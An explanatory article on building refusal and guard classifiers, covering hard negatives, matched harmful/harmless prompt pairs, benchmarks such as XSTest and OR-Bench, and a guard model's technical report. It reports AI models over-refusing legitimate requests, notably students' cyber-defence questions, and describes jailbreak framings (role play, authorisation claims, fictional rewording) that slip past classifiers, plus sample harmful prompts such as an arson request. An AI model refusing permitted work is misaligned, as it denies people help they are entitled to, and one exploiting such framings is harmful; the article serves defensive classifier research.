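# Training refusal classifiers with hard negatives and contrastive losses

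## What a refusal classifier decides and where it goes wrong

A refusal classifier is the part of an AI system that decides whether to answer a request or refuse it. Developers of chat assistants and coding agents use these classifiers to withhold help with weapons, fraud, break-ins into computer networks and similar harms. Their most serious errors involve look-alikes, such as a student's harmless question about how a famous hack worked, or a harmful request carefully worded to seem harmless. Much of the work on reducing these errors uses two methods. The first is to deliberately include look-alikes in the training data; the harmless ones are called hard negatives. The second is contrastive training, which adjusts a model's internal encoding of requests so that harmful and harmless ones end up far apart even when their wording is similar.

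### From score to decision

Most refusal classifiers give each request a score that should be higher the more harmful the request is. The system refuses requests that score above a threshold and answers the rest.

There is often a third outcome, which is to send the request elsewhere for a closer look. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind design with two thresholds. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and passes the uncertain ones in between to a large language model. It needed the large model for fewer than 10% of requests and still missed fewer attacks than the large model did alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's version, in which a first stage that uses little compute sends roughly a tenth of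 traffic to a second stage that uses more. A flag from the first stage only leads to a second check, so Anthropic can let that stage flag far more requests than if every flag meant a refusal.

Lowering a refusal classifier's threshold can only add flags. The classifier will catch at least as many harmful requests as before and block at least as many harmless ones, even though it has not improved. A report that a new method "catches more harm" therefore means little on its own. It is more useful to compare how many harmful requests each method catches at the same false alarm rate.

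### Three forms and their boundaries

A classifier's decision boundary separates the requests it allows from those it blocks. What the boundary consists of depends on the classifier's form, and three forms are common.

A guard model is a separate model that runs beside the one that answers. Meta's Llama Guard 3, for example, takes in a request and produces the word "safe" or "unsafe". Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, turn that verdict into a score by comparing the probabilities of the two words:

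score = log P(unsafe) − log P(safe)

With a threshold of 0, the boundary lies where both words are equally likely. If the threshold is raised to 2, the system acts only when the odds in favour of "unsafe" are at least about seven to one.

A probe is much smaller. While a language model processes a request, it produces long vectors of numbers at each layer, its activations, and a probe is a little classifier that takes those vectors as input. It costs next to nothing to run because the answering model has to compute the activations anyway. The simplest kind averages the activation vectors over all the tokens (word pieces) of the request to get one vector *x*, and flags the request when

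*w* · *x* + *b* > *t*

where training sets the weights *w* and the offset *b*, and the developer picks the threshold *t*. The boundary here is a flat surface in the space of activations. Changing *t* slides the surface back and forth but cannot tilt it; only new weights, or new activations underneath, can do that. (The better probes that Kramár and colleagues tested have curved boundaries, but the threshold plays the same part.) Dependence on the activations is also the weak point of a probe. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) documents what happens when a developer updates the answering model and leaves the probe and its threshold alone: the share of harmless prompts over the threshold shifts, even though the probe ranks prompts by harmfulness about as well as before.

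The third form is the answering model itself, trained to decline some requests. It normally either refuses or doesn't, with no threshold to adjust, so it has one pair of error rates, whereas a guard model or a probe has a different pair for every threshold. Developers can move the boundary by training the model further or by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request. Researchers can still extract a graded score, as Mishra and colleagues did by using the probability that the reply begins with one of eight typical refusal openers, such as "Sorry" or "Unfortunately".

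"Boundary" is a little ambiguous in this third case, because it could separate harmful requests from harmless ones or refused requests from answered ones. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), activations at the end of the user's instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those just before the reply cluster by whether the model will refuse. A model can therefore encode a request as harmful and answer it anyway, and a probe might catch such requests. Mishra and colleagues tested this on 15 models, using prompts made harder to classify by rewording, persuasive framing and jailbreak-style wrappers. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless prompts as the model refused. Probes on activations from just before the reply caught 44% of the harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals. But the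 gain tracked the model's own decision to refuse, and part of it came from refusals whose wording the automatic check missed, so the 12-point difference overstates how much extra information about harm the probes provided.

### Counting the errors

Harmful requests are the positive class because the classifier is meant to find them, and harmless requests are the negative class. A false positive is a harmless request that the system blocks, and a false negative is a harmful request that it lets through. When an answering model refuses a harmless request, the error is usually called over-refusal.

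For *XSTest*, an early test set, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary, and 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. They sorted the replies of several models by hand. The following counts are for Mistral-7B, a small open model, with a system prompt that told it to be careful, and they treat partial refusals as refusals.

| | Refused | Answered | Total |
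|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 193 | 7 | 200 |
| Harmless requests | 47 | 203 | 250 |

Three rates follow from the table:

- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refused: 47 / 250 = 18.8%.
- Recall is the share of harmful requests that it refused: 193 / 200 = 96.5%.
- Precision is the share of its refusals that fell on harmful requests: 193 / 240 = 80.4%.

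Without the cautious system prompt, the same model refused only 4 of the harmless prompts, but also only 72 of the harmful ones. Recall was 36% and the false-positive rate 1.6%. Neither version beats the other on both rates, so the system prompt bought safety with false alarms. GPT-4 is a different story. It refused 21 of the harmless prompts and 199 of the harmful ones, which is better than the cautious Mistral in both columns. On these prompts, at least, GPT-4 had a better boundary, and no argument about the relative cost of the two errors can reverse that. (All of these models date from 2023.)

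Precision, unlike the false-positive rate and recall, depends on how common harmful requests are. They make up 44% of the prompts in XSTest. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, and the false-positive rate and recall stayed as they are in the table, the model would refuse about 97 harmful requests and nearly 18,800 harmless ones out of 100,000, for a precision of about half a percent. This exaggerates the problem, since most real requests look nothing like the trick questions in XSTest, but it shows why respectable precision on a balanced test set is a poor guide to precision in use.

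### The keyword shortcut

*Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that refused to answer "How do I kill a Python process?", a question programmers ask when a program hangs.

Training could produce that refusal. If a training set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and "kill" occurs in 90 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones, a classifier that weighs words one by one will treat "kill" as multiplying the odds of harm by nine. "Python" and "process" could lower those odds, but only if enough of the harmless requests contain them. Otherwise the classifier will rely on "kill" alone, and because that rule works well on the training data, training won't correct it. Röttger and colleagues suspected a similar cause for the refusals of Meta's Llama 2, but they could not check because Meta had not published the training data.

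Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, avoided that obstacle by training a model themselves. They took a set of harmful requests and had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.63% of these cleaned-up requests. After fine-tuning (further training) to refuse the harmful originals, it refused 100% of the cleaned-up requests.

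The 100% is weaker evidence than it looks, since a model trained only on refusals may well refuse everything. In a second run, which is better evidence, harmless requests with proper answers carried 80% of the training weight. The model still refused 71% of the cleaned-up requests, but only 45% of their loosest paraphrases. Refusal fell as resemblance to the harmful training examples fell, as expected if the model relies on a shortcut. A model can learn to treat even bland phrases like "create a video" or "Can you help me" as signs of harm if they keep appearing in requests it learns to refuse.

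Guard models differ widely in how often they flag harmless prompts that contain suspicious words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares several guards on harmless prompts containing one, two or three words typical of attacks on AI systems. The Granite guard's false-positive rate rose from 1.77% with one such word to 10.62% with three, while Llama Guard 3's rose from zero to 0.88%. The groups are small, about 113 prompts each by the published counts, so Granite's rise is from 2 errors to 12. On XSTest, *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.80% for its own guard model. Good recent guards seem to mostly avoid flagging prompts for their wording alone, but further training can bring the problem back. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports an experiment in which fine-tuning on harmful requests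 raised a guard's flag rate on harmless prompts with harm-related words from 0.4% to 9%. The harmless half of the training data contained no such words.

Relying on alarming vocabulary also causes misses. A request to track a former partner's phone may contain few alarming words if it is worded as a question about family safety. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for closer study missed 8.58% of short, direct requests for help with cyberattacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote such requests as a natural part of a story, the probe missed 42.46%.

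### Refusing the defenders

Harmless and harmful requests overlap most in vocabulary in computer security, because defenders have to study attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026), a study from Scale AI, analysed 2,390 requests that students made to language models while defending live systems against professional attackers in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Every request was legitimate, so every refusal was a false positive.

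The study's three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a machine's configuration more secure) and 34.3% of those about malware analysis, but none about log analysis, which involves little attack vocabulary. They refused 30.5% of requests containing at least one of eleven attack-related words, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the rest, which gives the study's headline ratio of 2.72.

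Requests that included a statement such as "I'm on the blue team" were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for requests without one. When the researchers removed the statement, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. One possible reason is that attackers make the same claim, so training has made it a warning sign.

The researchers counted refusals by matching phrases, and their count includes soft refusals and vague answers. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary for general readers, nevertheless calls the 12.2% "outright refusal". In a sample of 200 replies, phrase matching found refusals in 50% and human readers found them in 35%, so the true rates are probably lower than those reported. The paper's text does not give the number of requests in each task category, which makes the 43.8% hard to interpret.

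The ratio of 2.72 is also easy to over-read. The paper describes the two groups of requests as semantically equivalent, but they are different requests from different moments of the competition, and those containing "exploit" may have asked for riskier things. The published rates imply that the eleven words appeared in only about one request in twenty, and that about seven in eight refusals were of requests containing none of them. Campbell and colleagues found that attack words and authorisation claims together predict refusals barely better than chance (0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while a numerical encoding of the whole request predicts them fairly well (0.827). So the models had learned to refuse a broader range of attack-like text than a list of forbidden words would cover, and that range includes honest defensive work.

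The competition data contain no harmful requests, so the study also provides no basis for ranking the three models. Llama's 6.6% could reflect a better boundary than Claude's, or just a greater tendency to answer everything.

### Near the boundary and far from it

The defenders' refusals are false positives near a policy boundary, where a request shares its topic and words with something the policy forbids. Other false positives occur on ordinary traffic far from any forbidden topic. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open guard model from Astroware AI, describes one example. An early version of the training data included translations of harmful requests but not of harmless ones. The resulting classifier learned to associate non-Latin script with harm, and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

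Fixing that error took harmless text in the affected languages. More harmless questions about malware would not have helped, because the sentence doesn't resemble one. But to learn how malware analysis differs from writing malware, a classifier needs harmless requests on the same narrow topic, which no amount of everyday text can replace. The *HaloGuard 1.0* data therefore include two separate harmless pools: look-alikes for each forbidden topic (48% of all records) and everyday requests (17%). The remaining records are harmful requests.

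In practice, the separation is imperfect. When Xue and colleagues trained a Llama 3 variant on refusals plus about 22,000 ordinary instructions with answers, the model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. When they replaced the ordinary instructions with 248 cleaned-up versions of the harmful requests, that figure fell to 1%. Data near the boundary fixed an error far from it, presumably because the model had learned to refuse based on general phrasing that also appears in mathematics problems. But the new mix also increased the share of harmful requests that the model answered, from 1.4% to 8% on one set.

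False-positive rates on ordinary prompts and on harmless prompts that resemble attacks need to be measured separately, because they differ so much. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.71% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks. A single average would hide both this difference and which group produces more false alarms in total. If one harmless request in a hundred were a security question of that kind, ordinary traffic would still produce about ten times as many false alarms. Google DeepMind's choice of threshold reflects this, with a weight of 50 on false positives in ordinary traffic and 2 on those among the security questions. These weights are sensible for a general assistant, but a security company whose staff ask such questions all day would want different ones.

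### Two meanings of "hard negative"

Kramár and colleagues use the term "hard negatives" for their harmless security questions, such as how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax exploited a flaw in the Apache Struts software. The term comes from classification, and work on guard models and probes generally uses it in the same way. A negative is a member of the negative class, here a request that the system should answer, and it is hard if the classifier is likely to mistake it for a positive. A harmful request can never be a hard negative in this sense, however well disguised it is.

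Contrastive learning also uses "hard negative" to describe a relation between two examples. Its training objectives compare the model's representation of one example, the anchor, with its representations of others, where a representation is the vector that encodes an example. Any example from the other class is a negative for that anchor, and it is a hard negative if the two representations are close together. For the harmful anchor "How do I kill a person?", the question about the Python process is a hard negative, so the two meanings agree. The disguised request to track a former partner's phone is a hard negative for a harmless anchor, such as a parent's question about sharing locations within the family.

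This difference affects how to interpret a claim that a method "adds hard negatives". In the classification sense, the developers added harmless requests, so the first thing to check is whether the false-positive rate fell, and the second is whether recall also fell. In the contrastive sense, they may have added disguised harmful requests as well, or only those, and the risk may instead be more false alarms.

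## Writing matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests

A matched pair is a harmful request and a harmless one that share a topic and much of their wording but ask for different things. "How do I kill a person?" and "How do I kill a Python process?" are a simple pair. A classifier trained on both can't separate them by the word "kill", because it appears in both.

### The policy comes first

Developers need a written policy on which requests the system should refuse before they can label the two halves of a pair. OpenAI gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, and *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) cites it as a borderline question that a model should answer. A shoplifter could learn from the same answer, so the label depends on whether the policy gives more weight to the user's stated purpose or to what the answer would let someone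 do.

Most policies rely on some mix of purpose, specificity and operational detail. A question about how arsonists choose targets is general, while a question about one particular warehouse is specific. An answer contains operational detail if someone could follow it as instructions. The three criteria usually lead to the same label, but a novelist who wants a working recipe for explosives has an innocent purpose and is asking for operational detail, so the policy needs a rule for which criterion takes priority.

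Even careful authors have trouble labeling requests framed as fiction. In XSTest, Röttger and colleagues label a film director's question about blowing up a fake hospital as safe. They also suggest that a developer might reasonably refuse to explain how to stage a massacre for a TV show, because a model that answers anything framed as fiction is easy to abuse. Under that policy, the director's question would probably be labeled unsafe, and a classifier trained on the original label would learn the wrong boundary.

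### Counterfactual edits

The idea of training on matched pairs comes from ordinary text classification. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit film reviews so that a negative review became positive or the reverse. They told the workers to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. The researchers read every edit, rejected about 2%, and had 1,707 pairs for training. Each revision took about five minutes and cost 65 cents.

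They then compared classifiers trained on equal amounts of data, about 3,400 reviews, with and without the edits. The table gives accuracy in percent for a simple classifier that weighs each word separately and for BERT, an early pretrained language model.

| Training data | Word-based, original reviews | Word-based, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
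| Originals only | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| Originals and their edits | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

When trained without the edits, the word-based classifier barely beat chance on edited reviews. It had learned that "horror" predicts a bad review and "romantic" a good one. Editors had no reason to change either word, so adding the edits to the training set made each word appear equally often in both classes, and neither predicted the label any longer.

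Edits could remove the "kill" shortcut in the same way. If the word occurs in 90 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones, a developer can write a counterpart to each request that keeps the word but has the opposite label. "Kill" will then occur in 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, so its presence won't change the odds that a request is harmful.

Training on the edits lowered these two classifiers' accuracy on original reviews by 1.4 and 1.7 points, but the other three classifier types in the study improved on both original reviews and trick cases. Classifiers trained on the edits also did better in 14 of 15 comparisons on product reviews, tweets and business reviews. These results are decent evidence that pairs improved the decision boundary for sentiment.

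The result was less favourable on a second task, in which the classifier had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. After training on 8,300 ordinary examples, BERT scored 77.8% on ordinary test pairs and 44.6% on pairs whose first sentence an editor had changed. After training on the same number of examples including edits, it scored 73.5% and 64.6%, a loss of 4.3 points on the ordinary pairs and a gain of 20 on the edited ones. Training on all 500,000 ordinary examples raised the score on edited pairs to only 54.3%.

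Editing also leaves traces that a classifier can detect. BERT distinguished edited film reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, and the word-based classifier scored just 58.3% on original reviews after training only on edited ones. If all the pairs come from one process, a classifier may learn traits of that process as well as the task.

### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used similar edits for testing. Specialists took examples from the test sets of ten datasets and made small changes that usually altered the correct answer. An example and its edited versions form a contrast set. The specialists wrote the edits without consulting a model, so that the sets would not reflect one model's weaknesses. For most of the datasets, each edit took one to three minutes.

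Models that did well on the original tests did worse on the edits. On film reviews, BERT fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. On a reading test that requires counting and arithmetic, another model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. When the researchers took four of the tests themselves, their scores fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points, which suggests that the models' drops weren't just due to the edits being harder or more confusing.

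Gardner and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every member right. It ranged from 8.0% to 78.8% across the ten datasets. This measure suits refusal classifiers well. If both requests in every pair contain "kill", a classifier that refuses any request with that word has an accuracy of 50% and a consistency of zero. A classifier that refuses everything scores the same. Changing the threshold can't raise either classifier's consistency, because a pair is counted as correct only if the harmful request scores above the threshold and the harmless one below it.

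A low consistency score proves that the classifier's boundary is wrong somewhere, but a high score is much weaker evidence that the boundary is right, because no contrast set can include every request close to an example.

Small edits also tend to be simplistic, which is a drawback in training data. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger changes to film reviews while keeping some resemblance to the original. In some settings, training on these looser rewrites produced better sentiment classifiers than training on hand-made edits. For refusals, this suggests that a harmless counterpart can differ from the harmful request by more than a single word, and may be more useful if it resembles something a person would type.

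Gardner and colleagues doubted that anyone could automate the writing of contrast sets. They argued that moving an example across the decision boundary usually takes a model that can already do the task. Developers of refusal classifiers now use language models to write them, so any mistakes those models make about what is harmful carry over into the datasets.

### Look-alikes written by hand and by machine

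XSTest contains 250 safe prompts, which its authors wrote with some help from GPT-4 in finding words with double meanings. The prompts fall into ten types of 25 each, including figures of speech ("kill time"), safe targets ("kill weeds"), video games, definitions, historical events and the private details of fictional characters. The authors then made the smallest edit to each prompt that would make it clearly unsafe. In the four types that cover discrimination and privacy, each unsafe prompt is paired with two safe ones, so there are 200 unsafe prompts rather than 250.

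Handwritten pairs are clean but few, and these are all single questions in English. The published agreement figures cover how annotators sorted the models' replies, so the prompts' labels rest on their writers' judgement. That is probably fine for prompts about weeds and Python processes, but it matters more for privacy, where the "safe" prompts include a request for James Bond's social security number. The set is also easier for newer models. Cui and colleagues reported in 2024 that Llama 3 70B already handled nearly all of the 250 safe prompts properly.

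Cui and colleagues automated the process to get 80,000 prompts. They had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and then turn each one into five harmless prompts that other models might refuse. The first rewrites were poor because Mixtral tended to move the crime into a film or ask for bomb-making steps that comply with the law. The researchers prohibited both approaches and added five good rewrites to the instructions as examples.

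Some rewrites were still harmful, so three models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) voted on each. Against expert labels, the majority vote wrongly rejected 4% of harmless prompts and wrongly accepted 16% of harmful ones. If 100 of every 1,000 rewrites were harmful before the vote, the harmful share afterwards would be

(100 × 0.16) / (900 × 0.96 + 100 × 0.16) = 1.8%

The researchers put the initial share below 10%, so the true figure may be lower than 1.8%. Even so, 1.8% of 80,000 is more than 1,400 harmful prompts labeled harmless, and each would train a classifier to allow a harmful request.

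If the vote went against a prompt, Mistral 7B answered it, and the prompt still entered the dataset if the moderators judged the answer safe. This keeps harmless prompts that merely contain alarming words, but it could also admit a harmful prompt if Mistral's answer was vague or useless.

Wrong labels probably matter most in the hard subset. It consists of about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused, and good models tend to refuse prompts that really are harmful. A developer who trains on this subset should have people read it first. Across all 32 models tested, those that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless look-alikes, with a rank correlation of 0.89, so for most of them greater safety came with more over-refusal.

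Other generators target a model's weaknesses more directly. PHTest, which Cui and colleagues mention as concurrent work, tailors its look-alikes to the model under test. One rewriting instruction in *EVOREFUSE* (2025) has a language model fill a prompt with sensitive words, keep it harmless, and explain why it is harmless. The explanation gives a reviewer something to check, but it is weak evidence for the label when the same model wrote both the prompt and the explanation. Tailored prompts find one model's errors efficiently but may suit other models poorly, which is why Gardner and colleagues wrote their examples without a model.

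These look-alikes all resemble harmful requests in topic and vocabulary, but others resemble them in framing. People who want to get past a refusal classifier often frame the request as role play or an elaborate hypothetical. If only harmful training prompts are framed this way, a classifier will learn to refuse the framing itself. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) presents the WildJailbreak dataset, which therefore includes harmless prompts both with and without such framing. Its 262,000 examples include 50,050 plain harmless prompts, such as a question about bacteria in raw sushi, and 78,706 harmless prompts with jailbreak-like framing. One of the framed prompts begins by saying that some circles find it quite ordinary to treat people differently according to their dominant hand. It sounds like an attempt to elicit discriminatory text, but little is at stake in the subject.

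### From a policy file to a training pair

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a more systematic approach. Astroware wrote the policy first and derived every pair from it.

The policy has 46 files, of which 29 cover kinds of harm and 17 cover everyday subjects such as cooking, programming and school work. The files divide into 490 categories and then 2,940 subcategories. This fine division makes pairing possible, because a subcategory as specific as "choosing and applying flammable substances to spread a fire" has an obvious harmless counterpart, which a broad label like "violence" lacks. Each harm file also has a risk tier that determines how much nearby material the guard should allow. The allowance is narrow for chemical weapons and broad for drugs and fraud.

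For each harmful subcategory, the file lists surface cues and likely confusions. Cues are words that harmful and legitimate requests share, and confusions are the legitimate uses a classifier is most likely to flag by mistake. The cues in the published arson entry are "accelerant", "flammable liquid", "pour pattern" and "ignition point". Its confusions are analysis of fire investigation reports, forensic detection of accelerants, fire science education and lighting campfires.

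The next step is to write a harmless mirror for the subcategory. The mirror specifies a legitimate topic that uses the same vocabulary, from one of nine angles: legal, historical, scientific, statistical, journalistic, policy, clinical or forensic, detection or enforcement, and etymological. It must name four to six real statutes, cases, agencies, datasets or incidents, and end with an instruction to leave out operational detail. If a harmful subcategory has no mirror, the software that assembles the dataset stops with an error. Astroware checked the named sources with a search tool and corrected about 3% of them.

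A language model then writes the two requests together, imitating the length and tone of a real user's prompt so that neither side looks more artificial than the other. For arson, a pair written along these lines might be:

- Harmful: "I want to burn down a warehouse. Which accelerant should I use, and where should the ignition point be?"
- Harmless: "I'm studying a warehouse fire. How do investigators work out which accelerant someone used and where the ignition point was?"

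Both requests contain "warehouse", "accelerant" and "ignition point", so a classifier can't use those words to tell them apart. In the first, the user asks how to choose a substance and a location for a future fire. In the second, the user asks how to identify those used in a past fire, and a good answer would describe laboratory tests and burn marks.

"Investigators" and "studying" still appear only in the harmless request, so a classifier could learn to treat them as signs that a request is harmless. Someone might then claim to be an investigator and ask which accelerant would leave the fewest traces. Under a policy that accounts for operational detail, this request is harmful whatever the claimed profession, so the training set should include examples like it.

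Astroware applies the same wrappers, more than 60 in all, to both harmful and harmless requests. They include role play, claims of authorisation and research pretexts, along with mechanical changes such as encoding the text or placing it in a code block. If half of the requests that claim authorisation are harmful, the claim is no evidence either way. The company did not use the role-play and pretext wrappers in its translated data, so this protection is weaker in other languages.

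Before a prompt enters the dataset, several checks test whether its label fits its content, remove nearly empty prompts, and catch refusals that the language model produced in place of a prompt. The most important check for pairs looks for operational instructions on the harmless side and rejects or rewrites any prompt that contains them. A separate model compares prompts with the policy and rewrites those that no longer fit it. Astroware also logs rejections, because a policy file that keeps producing bad prompts is probably unclear.

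The paired prompts differ in more than intent, although the company claims that they keep topic and vocabulary fixed and vary only intent. The harmless prompts also have less operational detail, a scholarly or defensive viewpoint and perhaps the names of real agencies, and a classifier could learn any of these differences as a new shortcut. The matching is also looser among the finished prompts than among the subcategories. The source data contain 155,769 harmless twins, which would make 311,538 linked records if each had its own harmful partner, but only 231,231 records carry a link. Some harmful prompts must therefore have several twins, or some twins must have no recorded partner.

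### An ordinary loss on unusual data

Astroware trained the guard with cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models. For each request it is essentially

loss = −log *p*(correct label | request)

summed over the few tokens that make up the label. The loss treats the two members of a pair as unrelated examples and never compares them, as a contrastive loss would. All of the contrast is in the data.

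It can still have an effect. In a simple classifier that weighs words one by one, each harmful example raises the weights of its words by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the predicted probability of harm. Each harmless example lowers them in proportion to *p*. For a pair that the classifier can't yet tell apart, *p* is the same on both sides and the net push on a shared word is

(1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*

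which is zero once *p* reaches one half. A word that occurs in only one member gets a push with nothing to offset it. Cross-entropy on matched pairs therefore shifts the classifier's attention to whatever differs between them, whether that is the difference the policy cares about or an accident of how someone wrote the pair. A large language model is far more complicated than this, but it faces the same incentive.

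### HaloGuard's scores

Astroware released two versions of the guard, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, and tested them on seven public sets of prompts. It reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. The larger version averaged 92.1 and the smaller 90.9. The best rival open guard, PolyGuard-Qwen with 7 billion parameters, averaged 87.0.

The next table compares the larger version with whichever rival did best on each set. The last column shows whether Astroware also took training data from the same source. Using only the published training portions, as Astroware did, is legitimate, but it makes the test prompts more similar to its training data.

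| Test set | HaloGuard 4B | Best rival | Same source in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 87.4 | 81.0 | No |
| Aegis | 88.0 | 91.4 | Yes |
| Aegis 2.0 | 89.2 | 86.8 | Yes |
| ToxicChat | 84.5 | 75.6 | Yes |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 100.0 | No |
| HarmBench | 99.2 | 100.0 | No |
| WildGuardTest | 96.2 | 88.9 | Yes |

The guard's two largest leads are on test sets with a shared source. Of the three sets without a shared source, it leads only on OpenAI Moderation, and several guards score close to the maximum on the other two. Rival guards may have had similar advantages, since the team behind WildGuardTest also built one of them. The scores are good for such small models, but no outsider has checked the comparison behind the company's claim of "state of the art".

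The error rates of the larger version are also uncertain, because the report gives two sets of them. The smaller version has a false-positive rate of 4.3% and misses 9.5% of harmful prompts. For the larger version, these rates are 4.7% and 7.7% in one table but 3.5% and 9.6% in another. If the first table is right, the larger version misses fewer harmful prompts but raises slightly more false alarms, which might only reflect a different position on the same trade-off. If the second is right, it raises fewer false alarms and misses about as many harmful prompts, which would be a real improvement. Both conclusions appear in different parts of the report's text.

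The report gives only F1 for rival guards. A guard can separate harmful from harmless requests well and still have a low F1 if its threshold is badly chosen, and Astroware tuned a separate threshold for each of its own labels. Comparing recall at the same false-positive rate would have shown whether Astroware's guard separates the requests better.

The report gives no result on a dedicated set of look-alikes, which is more surprising because the guard was designed around them. The report describes XSTest as a test of over-refusal, but Astroware trained the guard on material derived from it and left it out of the evaluation.

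The report also doesn't show how much the pairs contributed, because neither the main text nor the appendices include a version trained without them. The guard also has a recent base model, 1.2 million training records, realistic phrasing and a large pool of everyday prompts, any of which could account for its lead. A test of the pairs' contribution would replace the mirrors with the same number of unpaired harmless prompts on the same topics, retrain the guard, and compare recall at an equal false-positive rate. Kaushik and colleagues did something close to this for film reviews, and their result is still better evidence for pairing than anything in Astroware's report.

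### When the text can't settle intent

Some pairs are impossible to write because the harmful and harmless requests would be the same sentence. Without the shopkeeper's introduction, the question about shoplifting is just "What are some popular shoplifting methods?", which shopkeepers, students and thieves all ask.

Suppose two in every hundred people who send this sentence intend to steal. Refusing it would stop those two and turn away the other 98. A classifier that sees only the text has to treat all hundred alike, however much data it is trained on.

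Pairing can make things worse here. If identical or nearly identical requests appear in training with both labels, cross-entropy pushes the classifier's score towards the share labelled harmful. That share is 2% among senders, but 50% in a dataset with one harmless request for every harmful one. The classifier would therefore learn to assign a 50% probability of harm to a question that is almost always innocent.

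It is usually better to base the policy on what the user requests. A policy could allow general descriptions of shoplifting and forbid help with defeating a particular security tag. The pair then becomes a question about common methods and a question about getting one jacket past the security gate, and an annotator can label both without guessing who sent them. Astroware describes its pairs in terms of intent, but it checks for operational instructions, which are visible in the text.

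Even a detailed policy leaves some cases open. Astroware's reviewers checked 1,420 of the guard's apparent errors and left 41 (2.9%) as ambiguous. The share would probably be higher for reviewers who hadn't written the policy themselves.

Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from the Qwen team, classifies requests as safe, controversial or unsafe, and the operator can decide how to handle the controversial ones. The middle label also helps when writing pairs, because a developer who can't decide whether a request is safe or unsafe can label it controversial instead of adding an arbitrary label to the training data.

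The middle label lets an operator choose between two points on the same curve of missed harm against false alarms, much as two thresholds would, but it doesn't by itself improve the trade-off. Suppose a guard labels 75% of harmful requests unsafe and 20% controversial, and 3% of harmless requests unsafe and 10% controversial. An operator who blocks only requests labeled unsafe gets a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 3%. Blocking both groups raises these to 95% and 13%.

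The choice between them can also distort comparisons. *HaloGuard 1.0* doesn't specify how Qwen3Guard's three labels were converted into the two that its test sets use. Qwen3Guard's weakest scores in that paper, between 65 and 70 on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, may partly reflect how Astroware counted the controversial group.

A third label can do better than a threshold if the operator uses it to get more information. The earlier conversation might show that the person asking about shoplifting runs a shop. On a platform for retail staff, having an account might be enough. The system could also ask the user what they need. But a thief can claim to own a shop, so asking works best when a truthful answer would narrow the request as well as explain it.

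## Mining hard cases and mixing the training set

Matched pairs cover the confusions that people anticipated while writing the policy, but a trained classifier also makes mistakes that nobody predicted. Developers usually find these by mining, which means running the classifier on a large pool of requests, identifying the ones it misclassifies, and using them in the next round of training.

### The mining loop

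For false positives, the loop has six steps:

1. Collect a large pool of requests that are probably harmless, such as a sample of ordinary traffic.
2. Score every request in the pool with the current classifier.
3. Take the requests with the highest scores.
4. Relabel them according to the written policy, by hand or with a separate model.
5. Add the harmless ones to the training set as hard negatives, and any harmful ones as positives.
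6. Retrain the classifier and go back to step 2.

To find harmful requests that the classifier misses, developers start with requests that are probably harmful, take those with the lowest scores, and add the ones that reviewers confirm as harmful to the training set.

The loop can stop when another round no longer reduces errors on a separate set of test requests. These requests have to differ from the training data in substance as well as wording, or a classifier could do well on the test just by recognising a topic from training. For *HaloGuard 1.0*, Astroware grouped each base prompt with its harmless twin, translations and reworded versions, and put each whole group in either the training set or the test set.

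### Harmful requests in the harmless pool

Relabeling is tedious, and it is tempting to skip it when almost everything in the pool is harmless. Suppose a pool of 100,000 requests contains 100 harmful ones, or 0.1%. The classifier flags 90 of these and 1% of the other 99,900, which gives 90 + 999 = 1,089 candidates. The harmful share among them is

90 / 1,089 = 8.3%

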